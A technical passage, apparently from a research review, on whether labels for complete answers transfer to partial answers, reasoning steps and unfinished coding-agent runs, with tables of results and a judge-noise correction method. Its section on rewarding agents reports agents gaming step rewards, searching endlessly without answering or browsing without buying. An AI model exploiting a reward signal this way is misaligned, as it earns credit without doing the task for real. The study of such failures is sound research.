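Agreement can fall below 50% even when judges prefer the winner's opening more often than the loser's. The judges could declare two openings the same, and Xie and colleagues' formula counts every such tie as a disagreement. If 20% of pairs were ties and the judges chose the winner's opening in 55% of the rest, agreement would be 44%. Ties are probably common after five tokens, since many chatbot answers begin with the same few words.

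The reward models and the judges agreed with each other more than 65% of the time at every length. If their choices were related only through the label, they would agree on about 49% of pairs after 5 tokens (0.57 × 0.45 + 0.43 × 0.55, ignoring ties). So both seem to respond to something in the visible words that the labels don't reflect.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, SP-PRM, cuts each pair of answers at random lengths, five times on average, and trains a reward model on the results. A second reward model, trained on complete answers, checks every pair of openings. If it prefers the loser's opening, the program drops the pair. Otherwise the pair gets the weight 1/H, where

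H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and p is the logistic function of the second model's score gap. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of about 1.4 and a gap of 4 gives about 11, so clear cases dominate the training. The filter relies on a full-answer model's scores for unfinished text, which Rashid and colleagues' theorem shows could be arbitrary. Xie and colleagues justify this by the model's agreement with the judges.

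They then used the trained scorer to guide two Llama 3 models, and GPT-4 compared the guided answers with unguided ones. The table gives the share of comparisons that the guided answer won or tied.

| Training of the guiding scorer | 3B model, guided token by token | 3B model, guided in 30-token chunks | 8B model, guided token by token | 8B model, guided in 30-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
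| Complete answers | 56.3% | 68.0% | 52.7% | 66.0% |
| Cut answers, all inherited labels | 46.0% | 64.7% | 47.7% | 62.0% |
| Cut answers, filtered and weighted | 57.0% | 74.3% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

Training on openings with unfiltered inherited labels did worse than not training on openings. Rashid and colleagues found that it did better for summaries and made no clear difference for HH-RLHF, so the benefit of unfiltered labels may depend on the task.

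Flipped labels may not be the cause of the failure. The unfiltered scorer led one model to write a recipe ending in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." If both openings in most training pairs are ordinary fluent text, even accurate labels do little to teach a scorer to penalize such repetition.

After full training, the largest reward model ranked the labelled winner's opening first in 64.7% of pairs at 50 tokens. No ordering of the openings can match the labels more often than the win-probability order, which by definition ranks the more frequent winner first. So if the 64.7% holds for pairs outside the training data, the flip rate (the share of inherited labels that contradict the win-probability order) is at most about 35% at 50 tokens. It could be much lower, since a better scorer might match more labels.

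### Completing the opening first

A different test is to have a language model finish the cut answer and then compare complete answers again. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* to check POET, a method that cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one before DPO training. The reward model ArmoRM compared the completed answer with the shorter one, which had not been cut.

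| Source of the answers | Source of the labels | Pairs that kept their order |
|---|---|---|
| Various models (the UltraFeedback dataset) | GPT-4 | 91.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | A weaker reward model | 93.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM | 98.5% |

These figures are high partly because the cut is mild. One answer doesn't change at all, and if the two are of similar length, the other loses only its last few words. In the 98.5% case, ArmoRM had supplied the original labels, so the test measures its consistency with its own earlier judgments. The average quality gap between winner and loser was also larger in that case (0.023, against 0.006 in the 93.8% case), and pairs with larger gaps are the most likely to keep their order.

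Xiao and colleagues also cut 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at many different lengths and completed each opening several times, which estimates the expected-value order. On average, the winner's opening led to better answers even when it was very short, and its lead grew with length, but more and more slowly. Even with this average lead, many pairs could have the opposite order. For example, 31% would if the leads were normally distributed with a mean of half their standard deviation.

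They also prove that DPO on equal-length openings has the same ideal generator as DPO on complete answers. But the proof assumes that the labels come from comparing openings on both the reward so far and the best that could follow. Inherited labels don't come from such a comparison, so they need the empirical check.

In training, POET usually helped. With DPO on UltraFeedback, it raised the win rate of Zephyr, a small chatbot model, from 12.9% to 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test that corrects for length. Xiao and colleagues suggest that POET works best when more pairs keep their order. In three Llama 3 settings that used a variant of DPO called SimPO, the rate at which pairs kept their order and the change in win rate did rise together:

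- 93.8% of pairs: a loss of 2.8 points
- 98.5%: a gain of 2.0
- 98.9%: a gain of 2.9

But Zephyr had the lowest rate, 91.4%, and gained 4.2 points with SimPO. The models differ in other ways, so these four results can't show how many reversals training can tolerate.

A further experiment with Zephyr and DPO suggests that POET helps mainly by removing differences in length. Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of cutting the answers:

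| Share kept | Win rate when each answer keeps that share of its own length | Win rate when both answers keep that share of the shorter one's length |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 24.9% |
| 75% | 16.2% | 26.7% |
| 100% | 12.9% | 24.7% |

Making the lengths equal adds about 8 to 12 points in every row, while changing how much text is cut has a much smaller effect. If labels partly reward length, as the lawyers' judgements of legal documents suggested, equal lengths prevent the generator from learning to favour length. The inherited labels must also be right often enough to be useful even when only a quarter of the shorter answer remains.

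### When the first few words decide the rest

The evidence from complete answers is stronger when researchers change the opening and watch what follows. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, write the first four tokens of each answer and a smaller one, Gemma 2 9B, write the rest. The average ArmoRM score was 0.147 for Gemma's own answers, 0.150 for the mixed answers and 0.151 for answers the large model wrote in full, so the four tokens closed about three quarters of the gap. They also made Gemma's word choices less random for this test, but varying that setting hardly changed the average score.

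With Llama 3 8B as the smaller model, an opening of at most eight tokens raised the score from 0.144 to 0.146, less than a third of the way to 0.151. The effect of an opening therefore depends on which model continues it, as the expected-value order suggests.

In one of their examples, a prompt called for a specific event, and the smaller model refused to give one. When the answer began with "A few years ago", the same model described an event in detail. That opening is better because of what it leads to, but a reader who compared only those four words with the start of a polite refusal would have little reason to prefer either.

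Answers to harmful requests are a similar case, because they usually start by either refusing or complying. In a test with 500 such requests, POET raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% for a model based on Mistral 7B, and from 78.3% to 87.3% for one based on Llama 3 8B. Xiao and colleagues expect the method to fail for tasks such as mathematics, where the last tokens can decide which answer is right.

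### Correlations between a part and the whole

Wang and colleagues also scored the first 100 tokens of Llama 3 8B's answers to UltraFeedback prompts. These scores correlated at 0.81 with those of the complete answers. About 20% of pairs would change order, by the formula used earlier for faces and images.

Some answers had fewer than 100 tokens, so the opening was the whole answer and the two scores were identical, which raises the correlation. If 30% of answers were that short and their scores were otherwise typical, the correlation for the rest would be 0.73. Wang and colleagues also pooled answers to different prompts, and some prompts may get high scores at every stage, as with the partly generated images of Yue and colleagues.

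*Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports how the correlation grows, using 50 HH-RLHF prompts and answers of up to 128 tokens. It also reports Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the flip rate is (1 − τ)/2.

| Tokens scored | Correlation with final score | Correlation if the score built up evenly | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
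| 32 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 29% |
| 96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 8% |

The third column gives the correlation we would expect if every token made an independent contribution of the same typical size to the final score. After a fraction f of the answer, that correlation is √f, because the opening is part of the whole. The actual correlation after 32 tokens is almost the same, so it is no evidence that the first quarter of an answer predicts anything about the rest. After 96 tokens the actual correlation is well above √f, which suggests that the last quarter changes the score less than earlier parts do.

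The search method in the same paper gives better evidence that early scores are useful. The program writes an answer in four blocks of 32 tokens, sampling several versions of each block and keeping the one that a full-answer reward model scores highest. One schedule samples 64 versions of the first block, then 32, 16 and 8 of the later ones, while another reverses the order.

Across eight language models answering HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the guided answer to an unguided one an average of 78% of the time under the first schedule and 72% under the reverse. Picking the best of 30 complete answers, which requires generating the same amount of text, produced an answer that GPT-4.1 preferred 70% of the time. If the scores of 32-token openings were arbitrary, the first schedule would waste more than half its samples. Weak scores for openings can therefore be useful when a program has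 many candidates to choose from.

### Training on half of each answer

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on cut answers with inherited labels, then tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons between complete answers. They used four preference datasets:

| Share of the answers kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
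| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 70.6% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 67.1% |

Training on half of each answer matched or nearly matched the accuracy of training on the full text. People wrote the answers in SHP, so the pattern doesn't come only from how language models write.

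These results don't show that 50% truncation leaves most pairs in the same order, because a model can learn the right order from many wrong labels if the errors are random. If a fifth of labels are wrong, an answer that people prefer 90% of the time is still recorded as preferred 74% of the time. The percentages also suggest that each answer was cut to half of its own length, which would leave the longer answer longer and keep any preference for length in the data.

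The totals also obscure changes in what the models learned. With Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on ordinary chat but rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning. The gain on RLHFlow at 50% came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. The labeled openings therefore differed from the full data in more than size.

Qi and colleagues used DPO on Skywork data to train Llama 3.1 8B, which started with a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on full answers raised the rate to 24.9%, and training on the first half of each answer raised it to 25.2%. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, slightly below the starting rate. Qi and colleagues warn that a generator trained on shortened answers may do well on such tests even if only the first part of its answers is aligned with human values.

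### Why the figures differ

The table gives the main results as the share of pairs that keep their order. The figure for Wang and colleagues is the estimate from their correlation.

| Study | Text compared | Comparison | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | First 5 tokens | GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 with human labels | Under 45% |
| Xie and colleagues | First 50 tokens | GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 with human labels | Under 65% |
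| Xie and colleagues | First 5 to 50 tokens | Reward models with human labels | 57–60% |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | First 32 tokens | A reward model with its own final scores | 71% |
| Wang and colleagues | First 100 tokens, or the whole answer if shorter | A reward model with its own final scores | About 80% |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | First 96 tokens of up to 128 | A reward model with its own final scores | 92% |
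| Xiao and colleagues | Longer answer cut to equal length, then completed | A reward model with labels from GPT-4 or a reward model | 91.4–98.9% |

The amount of text explains part of the range, but so does the choice of what to compare the openings with. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 70% of complete pairs, and reverses its own order on 29% of pairs when it sees only the first 32 tokens. If the two kinds of error are independent, its early scores match the human labels on

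0.71 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.30 ≈ 58%

of pairs. Xie and colleagues found 57% to 60% on the same dataset, at lengths on either side of 32 tokens. The 70% is an assumption, but it shows that their result can be consistent with the one in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. Even if a reward model kept its own order on 95% of pairs, it would match the human labels on only 68%.

Completing the answers makes the most difference when the openings are short. Five tokens give GPT-4 little to judge, but a language model may continue one opening into a refusal and the other into a useful answer. Short openings could therefore strongly affect the final quality despite the low figures from Xie and colleagues' judges. Xiao and colleagues completed openings of many lengths, but for the short ones they report only the average lead of the winner's opening, not how often the loser's opening did better.

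Automatic scorers made nearly all of these comparisons. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident first sentences, it will do so for both the opening and the complete answer, and its two rankings will agree whether or not readers prefer such sentences.

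## Do labels on whole solutions hold for single reasoning steps?

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, so the label on a finished solution usually records whether it was right, and nobody has to state a preference. Developers reuse these labels for unfinished work much as they reuse preference labels, and the known answers make it easier to see when the reuse goes wrong. But this evidence is about correctness, so it tells us little about which of two half-finished solutions a reader would prefer.

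### Two meanings of a step score

Some process reward models score a partial solution's *soundness*, meaning whether the work so far is free of error, and others score its *success rate*, the chance that it will end in a right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call only the first kind process reward models and call the second kind value models.

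Soundness and success rate come apart even on easy problems. A ten-sided polygon has 35 diagonals, and here are two ways to start counting them:

- **Opening A:** "Each corner has diagonals to 7 others, so there are 10 × 7 = 70 diagonals." This is wrong, because it counts every diagonal twice. But a solver who notices can halve the total and get 35.
- **Opening B:** "The diagonals are all the pairs of corners except the 10 sides." This is sound. A solver who knows that there are 45 pairs gets 35, but one who counts 10 × 9 = 90 pairs gets 80.

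Suppose step B is sounder than step A. A weak solver reaches the right answer 60% of the time from A and 20% from B, while a strong solver does so 90% of the time from A and 99% from B. Ranking the steps by the strong solver's success rate correctly places B first, but ranking them by the weak solver's success rate places A first.

Soundness can only get worse as a solution grows. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, define yₜ as 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. Adding a step can't remove an earlier error, so

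yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ.

By this definition, opening A stays unsound even after the solver corrects the total. (Jia and colleagues' main analysis leaves out solutions that correct themselves.)

The weak solver's success rate is 60% after opening A. It rises to nearly 100% if the next step halves the total and falls to nearly zero if the next step gives 70 as the final answer. If the same solver continues throughout, the rises and falls balance on average, as they do for the value of a noisy image. The success rate also depends on which solver continues, so Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, keep retraining their scorer on recent solutions while the solver is learning.

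Whether a label on a whole solution also holds for its opening steps depends on whether the label is meant to measure their chance of leading to a right answer or their soundness. The final result is a single random draw from the success rate of each opening, so it is noisy but unbiased evidence about that rate. For soundness, the label can be systematically wrong. For example, one solution might make its first mistake at step 2 but still get the right answer, while another makes its first mistake at step 6 and gets a wrong one. The label ranks the first solution higher, but after two to five steps only the second is sound.

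### Step labels from sampled continuations

Paying experts to check every step is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularised a cheaper method, in which a language model finishes the solution several times from each step and the step is labelled by the results. Training with these step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH (competition problems). Also using the scores to choose among several solutions raised accuracy to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH.

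Zhang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and tried two kinds of label. A *soft* label is the share of continuations that end in the right answer. A *hard* label marks the step as correct if at least one of them does. Eight is a small sample, as these calculations show:

| True success rate | Typical error of the soft label | Chance that the hard label is "correct" |
|---|---|---|
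| 5% | 8 points | 34% |
| 10% | 11 points | 57% |
| 30% | 16 points | 94% |
| 50% | 18 points | over 99% |

Comparisons between steps are also noisy. If one step has a success rate of 60% and another 40%, sampling eight continuations from each will rank them correctly 72% of the time, reverse them 14% of the time, and produce a tie 14% of the time.

More continuations would fix this, but the labels would still measure success rate rather than soundness. With the weak solver from the polygon example, the soft labels would settle at 60% for A and 20% for B, ranking A's mistake above B's sound step. With eight continuations, the hard label already marks A's mistake as correct 99.9% of the time and B's sound step only 83% of the time. With 100 continuations, even a step with a 5% success rate would almost always get the label "correct", whether or not it contained an error.

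### Right answers reached through wrong steps

How much the distinction matters depends on how often solvers get the right answer despite a mistake. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured this with 3,400 solutions written by twelve openly available language models. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or labeled the whole solution error-free. They didn't judge later steps, because these are hard to classify. For example, if a solver finds x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number.

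The table shows how often solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. The last column is a rough estimate of how many pairs would change order. It assumes that each pair has one right and one wrong final answer, and that first mistakes tend to occur at similar points in both kinds of solution. Under these assumptions, when the solution with the right answer contains a mistake, that mistake comes before the other solution's first mistake in at most half of the pairs.

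| Problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | Pairs whose soundness order is the opposite of the label at some length |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | up to 2% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | up to 9% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 32.2% | up to 16% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 51.8% | up to 26% |

So final answers indicate soundness well on easy problems but poorly on hard ones. The exact figures are less certain. Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each solution, added up to two more until three agreed, and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The experts agreed least often on the hardest problems. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept and marked as wrong, the first three experts agreed on the location of the error only 47.8% of the time, even though they had a reference solution. The figures also describe models from 2024,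 and current models may make fewer such mistakes.

### What a model learns from sampled labels

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on different kinds of step label and tested them on ProcessBench and Best-of-8. ProcessBench tests how well a model judges the soundness of reasoning, which it does by finding the first wrong step. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with errors and on solutions without them. In Best-of-8, the model chooses one of eight finished solutions, and the score is how often the chosen one has the right answer.

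| Source of the step labels | Solutions | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
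| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave by far the best average F1 with the least data. The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because those models learned from the same solutions. Between those two, sampled labels worked better on GSM8K, where solutions with right answers seldom contain mistakes, and much worse on Omni-MATH, where they often do. This is what one would expect if models mainly learn the success rate from sampled labels.

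In Best-of-8, the model trained on Zhang and colleagues' sampled labels came first and the one trained on human labels came third. But the four results lie within 1.6 points of each other, and all are below the 66.2% achieved by taking the most common answer. The test also gives full credit for a right answer reached through a mistake, so catching such mistakes does not raise a model's score.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge's labels matched those from sampled continuations on where the first error was, if there was one. About 40% passed, though some of the mismatches must be mistakes by the judge. A model trained on the solutions that passed did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, which makes sense if the aim is soundness, because a step either contains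 an error or doesn't.

Researchers still use ProcessBench to test process reward models. In a September 2026 comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, still has the best overall score, while a model trained on automatically generated step labels scores very low. These rankings mostly cover small, specialised scorers, so they are weak evidence about the best general models. In 2024, general language models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to criticise each step already did better than the specialised scorers then available.

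*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) labels steps without using human labels or final answers. The method inserts a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measures the probability a language model gives those signs. The position that makes the signs most probable is the model's best guess at the first error. Judging many solutions together and training a scorer on the result improved accuracy on ProcessBench by up to 15 points over the same language model judging each solution alone. This method targets soundness directly, but it inherits the language model's mistakes about mathematics.

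### Better use of final results

Several studies from 2026 try to get more out of labels based on final results. One problem is sampling error. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, most methods train the model to output 0.75. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* instead trains it to output a range of plausible success rates that makes 12 successes out of 16 a likely result. The range is a Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration κ, and its standard deviation is

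σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) ).

With a mean of 0.7, raising the concentration from 4 to 20 lowers the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10. A program that chooses among solutions can then mark down those with many uncertain steps. On four benchmarks of problems with images, this method picked a right answer from 16 candidates more often than a standard process reward model, by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points depending on the underlying model. The program can also stop sampling once the leading solution is reliably ahead. This used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy was slightly higher.

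This method handles noise in the estimated success rate, but it doesn't address the difference between a step's success rate and its correctness. If a solver repairs a certain mistake 90% of the time, the model should give that mistake a score of 0.9 with high confidence. As one would expect, the method detected errors about as well as a standard model.

Jia and colleagues try to recover soundness from final answers without sampling continuations. They assume a solution is right exactly when every step is right, so a wrong answer means at least one step is wrong. Their model estimates the probability pₜ that each opening contains an error, and training compares a weighted average of these probabilities with the final result. The weight on each opening is proportional to exp(pₜ/α), so openings with higher error probabilities count more. For openings with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8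 and 0.9, setting α to 0.2 gives a weighted average of 0.85, compared with a plain average of 0.48.

Using only the largest probability would match the assumption more closely, but it failed. The last opening is the whole solution, so the model could predict the final result from that alone, and it gave every earlier opening the same trivial score. Spreading the weight across all the openings forces the model to give the earlier ones informative scores.

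Jia and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, only the true soundness labels minimise the training loss. The proof assumes that every sound opening appears often enough in right solutions compared with wrong ones, and that right answers come only from right steps. The first assumption fails if the solver never reaches a right answer after some sound step, and the second fails if it reaches one despite a mistake. The method therefore identifies sound steps when sound reasoning nearly always leads to a right answer and unsound reasoning rarely does. It does better than other scorers trained only on final answers, but judging by the ProcessBench figures, hard problems would probably give it many misleading labels.

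Gao and colleagues aim to estimate the success rate instead. They copy a solution's final result to each of its openings as the training target, and they state explicitly that this label records whether that particular continuation succeeded, not whether each step was correct. Averaged over many solutions by the same solver, these labels give the success rate, as in Nikulkov's method for open-ended answers.

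Earlier scorers of this type learned only from the total score of a complete solution. Rashid and colleagues proved that, for reward models in general, such training leaves the scores of partial solutions undetermined. Training directly on partial solutions raised a very small model's average F1 on ProcessBench to 39.1, compared with 27.8 and 25.4 for two earlier methods. A success rate can therefore help locate errors, because a mistake usually lowers the chance of a right answer.

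### Predicting how a coding agent's run will end

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands, and it may take a hundred steps to fix one bug. Stopping hopeless runs early would save a lot of computation. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a checklist for the task and use it to score several unfinished runs, all cut off at the same step. The scores are meant to predict the chance that the finished fix will pass the project's tests, so the target here too is a success rate, not a preference.

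Choosing the best run doesn't require an accurate success rate. Yao and colleagues show that it is enough to order every pair of runs correctly, even if the gaps between their scores are distorted. The scores therefore don't have to be comparable between tasks, or between early and late steps.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the method solved 67.6% with Nemotron 3 Ultra, compared with 63.4% for the best rival method and 58.6% for choosing at random. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 71.4%, 69.4% and 64.5%. Part of the gain may come from the search, because the method keeps branching from promising runs, while its rivals choose among eight separate finished ones. Many runs had also finished by the cut-off. On tasks where every run was still unfinished after 20 steps, the method led its best rival by 1.8 points with Nemotron but trailed by 1.1 points with Qwen.

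Yao and colleagues also used the scores to train a smaller agent. In that setting, the scores agreed with the final test results on 60.9% of 21,938 pairs in which one run passed and the other failed. Even a perfect judge would fall well short of 100%, because each run shows only one of its possible endings. If two unfinished runs have success rates of 60% and 40%, the better one passes and the other fails 36% of the time, and the reverse happens 16% of the time. A judge who knew the true rates would agree with the results on 36/52, or 69%, of such pairs when their endings differ.

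The same scores fail when used to compare different points in a single run. Yao and colleagues scored each of 500 runs separately, every ten steps. Between step 10 and step 100, the average score rose from 0.431 to 0.852. The average true success rate would have stayed level, because the runs and their final results were the same throughout. Cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose from 0.755 to 3.514, while giving every run a 50% chance of success would have produced 0.693. The judge seems to have scored runs higher because they were longer. Yao and colleagues conclude that their method can rank runs of equal length but can't serve as a general process reward model.

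Predictions also have to be based on enough of the run. In one of Yao and colleagues' training experiments, agents trained on scores from the first 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps solved 48.1%, 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.7% of the test problems. The typical agent made its first edit around step 22 and began checking its edits around step 28, so the earliest scores mostly reflected how it had explored the code. The number of files the agent had opened that the correct fix would change was also a weak predictor of success.

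Early predictions can look better than they are when tasks vary in difficulty, as they can for images when prompts vary in difficulty. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measures how similarly different runs on the same task end, on a scale where 1 means they all end the same way. Four sets of coding runs scored between 0.71 and 0.82. A predictor could therefore score well by recognising hard tasks and still be unable to choose between two runs on the same task.

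The choice of cut-off also matters. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) measures progress in turns taken, because nobody knows what fraction of a run is complete until the run ends. It also follows one fixed group of runs that all last at least ten turns. Otherwise, short runs would drop out of the later measurements, and a change in which runs remain could look like a change in accuracy.

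For some tasks, the start of a run may not yet contain useful evidence. *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops a run only when its predictor's confidence in the result reaches a threshold. On the AgentClinic benchmark, the predictor's accuracy was near chance at every threshold. At a threshold of 80%, it stopped 25% of runs there, compared with 69% and 56% on two other benchmarks.

### Rewarding agents for avoiding mistakes

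Soundness can be a harmful training target even when the labels are accurate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simple step reward in which a language model finds the first mistake in a failed run and the agent gets credit for every turn before it. They compared this with a method that rewards only the final result:

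| Task | Effect of crediting the turns before the first mistake |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | Success rose by 3.2 points |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | Task score fell by 42 points |
| Search-R1 (answering questions with a search engine) | Success fell to 0% |

In WebShop, the agent earned credit for sensible browsing without buying anything. In Search-R1, it earned credit for searching but not for giving an answer, and in 96% of runs it never gave one. A run that keeps searching may contain no mistakes, and so be perfectly sound, but it cannot succeed without an answer. The problem was smaller for household chores because their steps usually have a fixed order, so correct early steps are also progress towards the goal. These experiments were preliminary and their set-ups differed, but the failures are too large for that to explain them.

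In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) report a related collapse in mathematics. When they trained a model on step scores alone, its answers grew shorter and eventually became meaningless strings. They suggest that low scores for early steps pushed the model away from whole solutions, including good later steps. Adding the final result to every step's score prevented the collapse. With a smaller model, this method scored 64.4% on the MATH test, versus 61.2% for training on final results alone.

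Chen and colleagues' remedy is to reward progress on a list of requirements. If a shopper needs a lotion of a certain size, scent and price but picks a body wash, the mistake lowers the credit for size and scent, which depend on the product, but not the credit for price. Choosing the lotion later restores the full credit. If a requirement is d links from the nearest uncorrected mistake, it keeps a fraction e^(−λd) of its credit, where λ sets how severe the penalty is.

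This is very different from the soundness rule, under which one error invalidates every later step. In a test on household chores, agents succeeded 84.2% of the time when a mistake removed all credit for the work that depended on it, 90.2% when it removed none, and 94.3% with a mild discount (λ = 0.5). Steps after a mistake may still contain useful work. Milder penalties also do less damage when the language model that marks the mistakes is wrong. For agents that use tools, *Prefix Executability* (2026) likewise separates how long a run lasts before its first invalid action from how often runs recover after one.

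In Search-R1, an agent given credit only for real progress eventually made three searches for every question and got none right. When Chen and colleagues also rewarded it for committing to an answer, it got 41.6% of new questions right, compared with 39.5% for training on final results alone.

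## How can one check whether a label transfers?

The developer has to collect new judgements of the degraded pairs. Some of these will contradict the clean labels just because judges are inconsistent, so the developer also has to measure how often judges repeat their own choices, and allow for that inconsistency when counting the preferences that degradation reversed.

### Designing the test

The developer must first decide which order the labels should match. For the judged order, people compare the noisy images or cut-off answers as they are. For the win-probability order, the developer completes both items several times, using the generator that will complete them in practice, and has people compare the results. If one item's completion wins 70% of the time, about 15 comparisons, each between two new completions, are enough for the majority to be right 95% of the time. At 60%, it takes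 about 65. For the expected-value order, people have to score the completions instead of choosing between them, and the result can depend on the scale, as it does in happiness surveys.

The pairs should cover several noise levels or prefix lengths, and both close and lopsided comparisons, because the flip rate is likely to vary with all of these. People's ratings of how strongly they prefer an item are a reasonable guide to closeness. In *DesignPref* (2025), a dataset of designers' choices between app screens, designers tended to agree more on the kinds of screen that drew more strong preferences (a correlation of 0.77 across 20 kinds). *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether some annotators' strength ratings predict another annotator's choice, and kept that annotator's vote out of the strength measure. A flip test also needs separate votes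 for measuring closeness and for setting the clean labels, because a pair with few votes can look lopsided by chance.

The test needs 2,400 degraded pairs, 400 for each combination of three noise levels and two degrees of closeness. Judging each degraded pair twice and rejudging 800 clean pairs once takes 5,600 judgements, about a thousandth of the 5.8 million needed to relabel Pick-a-Pic at ten noise levels.

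The repeated pairs should look like new questions. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, showed people 50 faint patterns and then the same 50 in a shuffled order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) where their first preference had been strong, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where it had been slight. With so few comparisons, the margins of error are about 13 and 18 percentage points. Moving to the scale's middle option, "about the same", would also count as a change.

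If the gap is much longer, the test can measure a change in the annotator's standards instead. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an annotator who had become more critical when rating some images again six months later. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant, which makes it easy to compare people's consistency, but a flip test needs a wider sample because some pairs are much harder to judge than others.

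### Correcting for judge noise

A pair's true order is the one that judges would choose more than half the time. Let a be the probability that a single judgement of a clean pair matches its true order, and b the same probability for a degraded pair. Let s be the share of pairs whose true order survives degradation, so the flip rate is 1 − s. Assume that errors in clean and degraded judgements are independent.

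If the order survives, the two judgements agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). If the order flips, they agree when exactly one is right, which has probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. Weighting these by s and 1 − s gives the share of pairs on which the judgements agree:

g = ½ + ½(2s − 1)k, where k = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The repeats supply a and b. Two judgements of the same clean pair agree with probability

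a² + (1 − a)² = ½ + ½(2a − 1)²,

and the same formula with b applies to degraded pairs. Solving for the surviving share gives

s = ½ + (2g − 1)/(2k).

As an invented example, suppose judges repeat their choice on 74% of clean pairs and 59% of degraded ones. These rates are close to those above for strong and slight preferences, although both of those came from complete answers. Then 2a − 1 = √0.48 ≈ 0.69 and 2b − 1 = √0.18 ≈ 0.42, so a ≈ 85%, b ≈ 71% and k ≈ 0.29. If the new judgements agree with the clean labels on 60% of pairs, s ≈ 0.84. The estimated flip rate is therefore only 16%, although the judgements disagree with the labels on 40% of pairs. Even with no flips, agreement would have been only 65%.

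The correction multiplies sampling error by 1/k, which is 3.4 here. With 400 pairs, the 95% margin is about 5 points for g and about 16 for s, so the flip rate could be anywhere from zero to 32%. These margins assume that a and b are known. If each repeat rate comes from a separate sample of 400 pairs, the margin on s grows to about 19 points, and with samples of 100 it grows to 25. Most of the added error comes from the degraded repeats, so collecting more of those reduces it most. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, which uses repeated judgements of words, cites a precision of 10–20% for noise estimates based on two passes.

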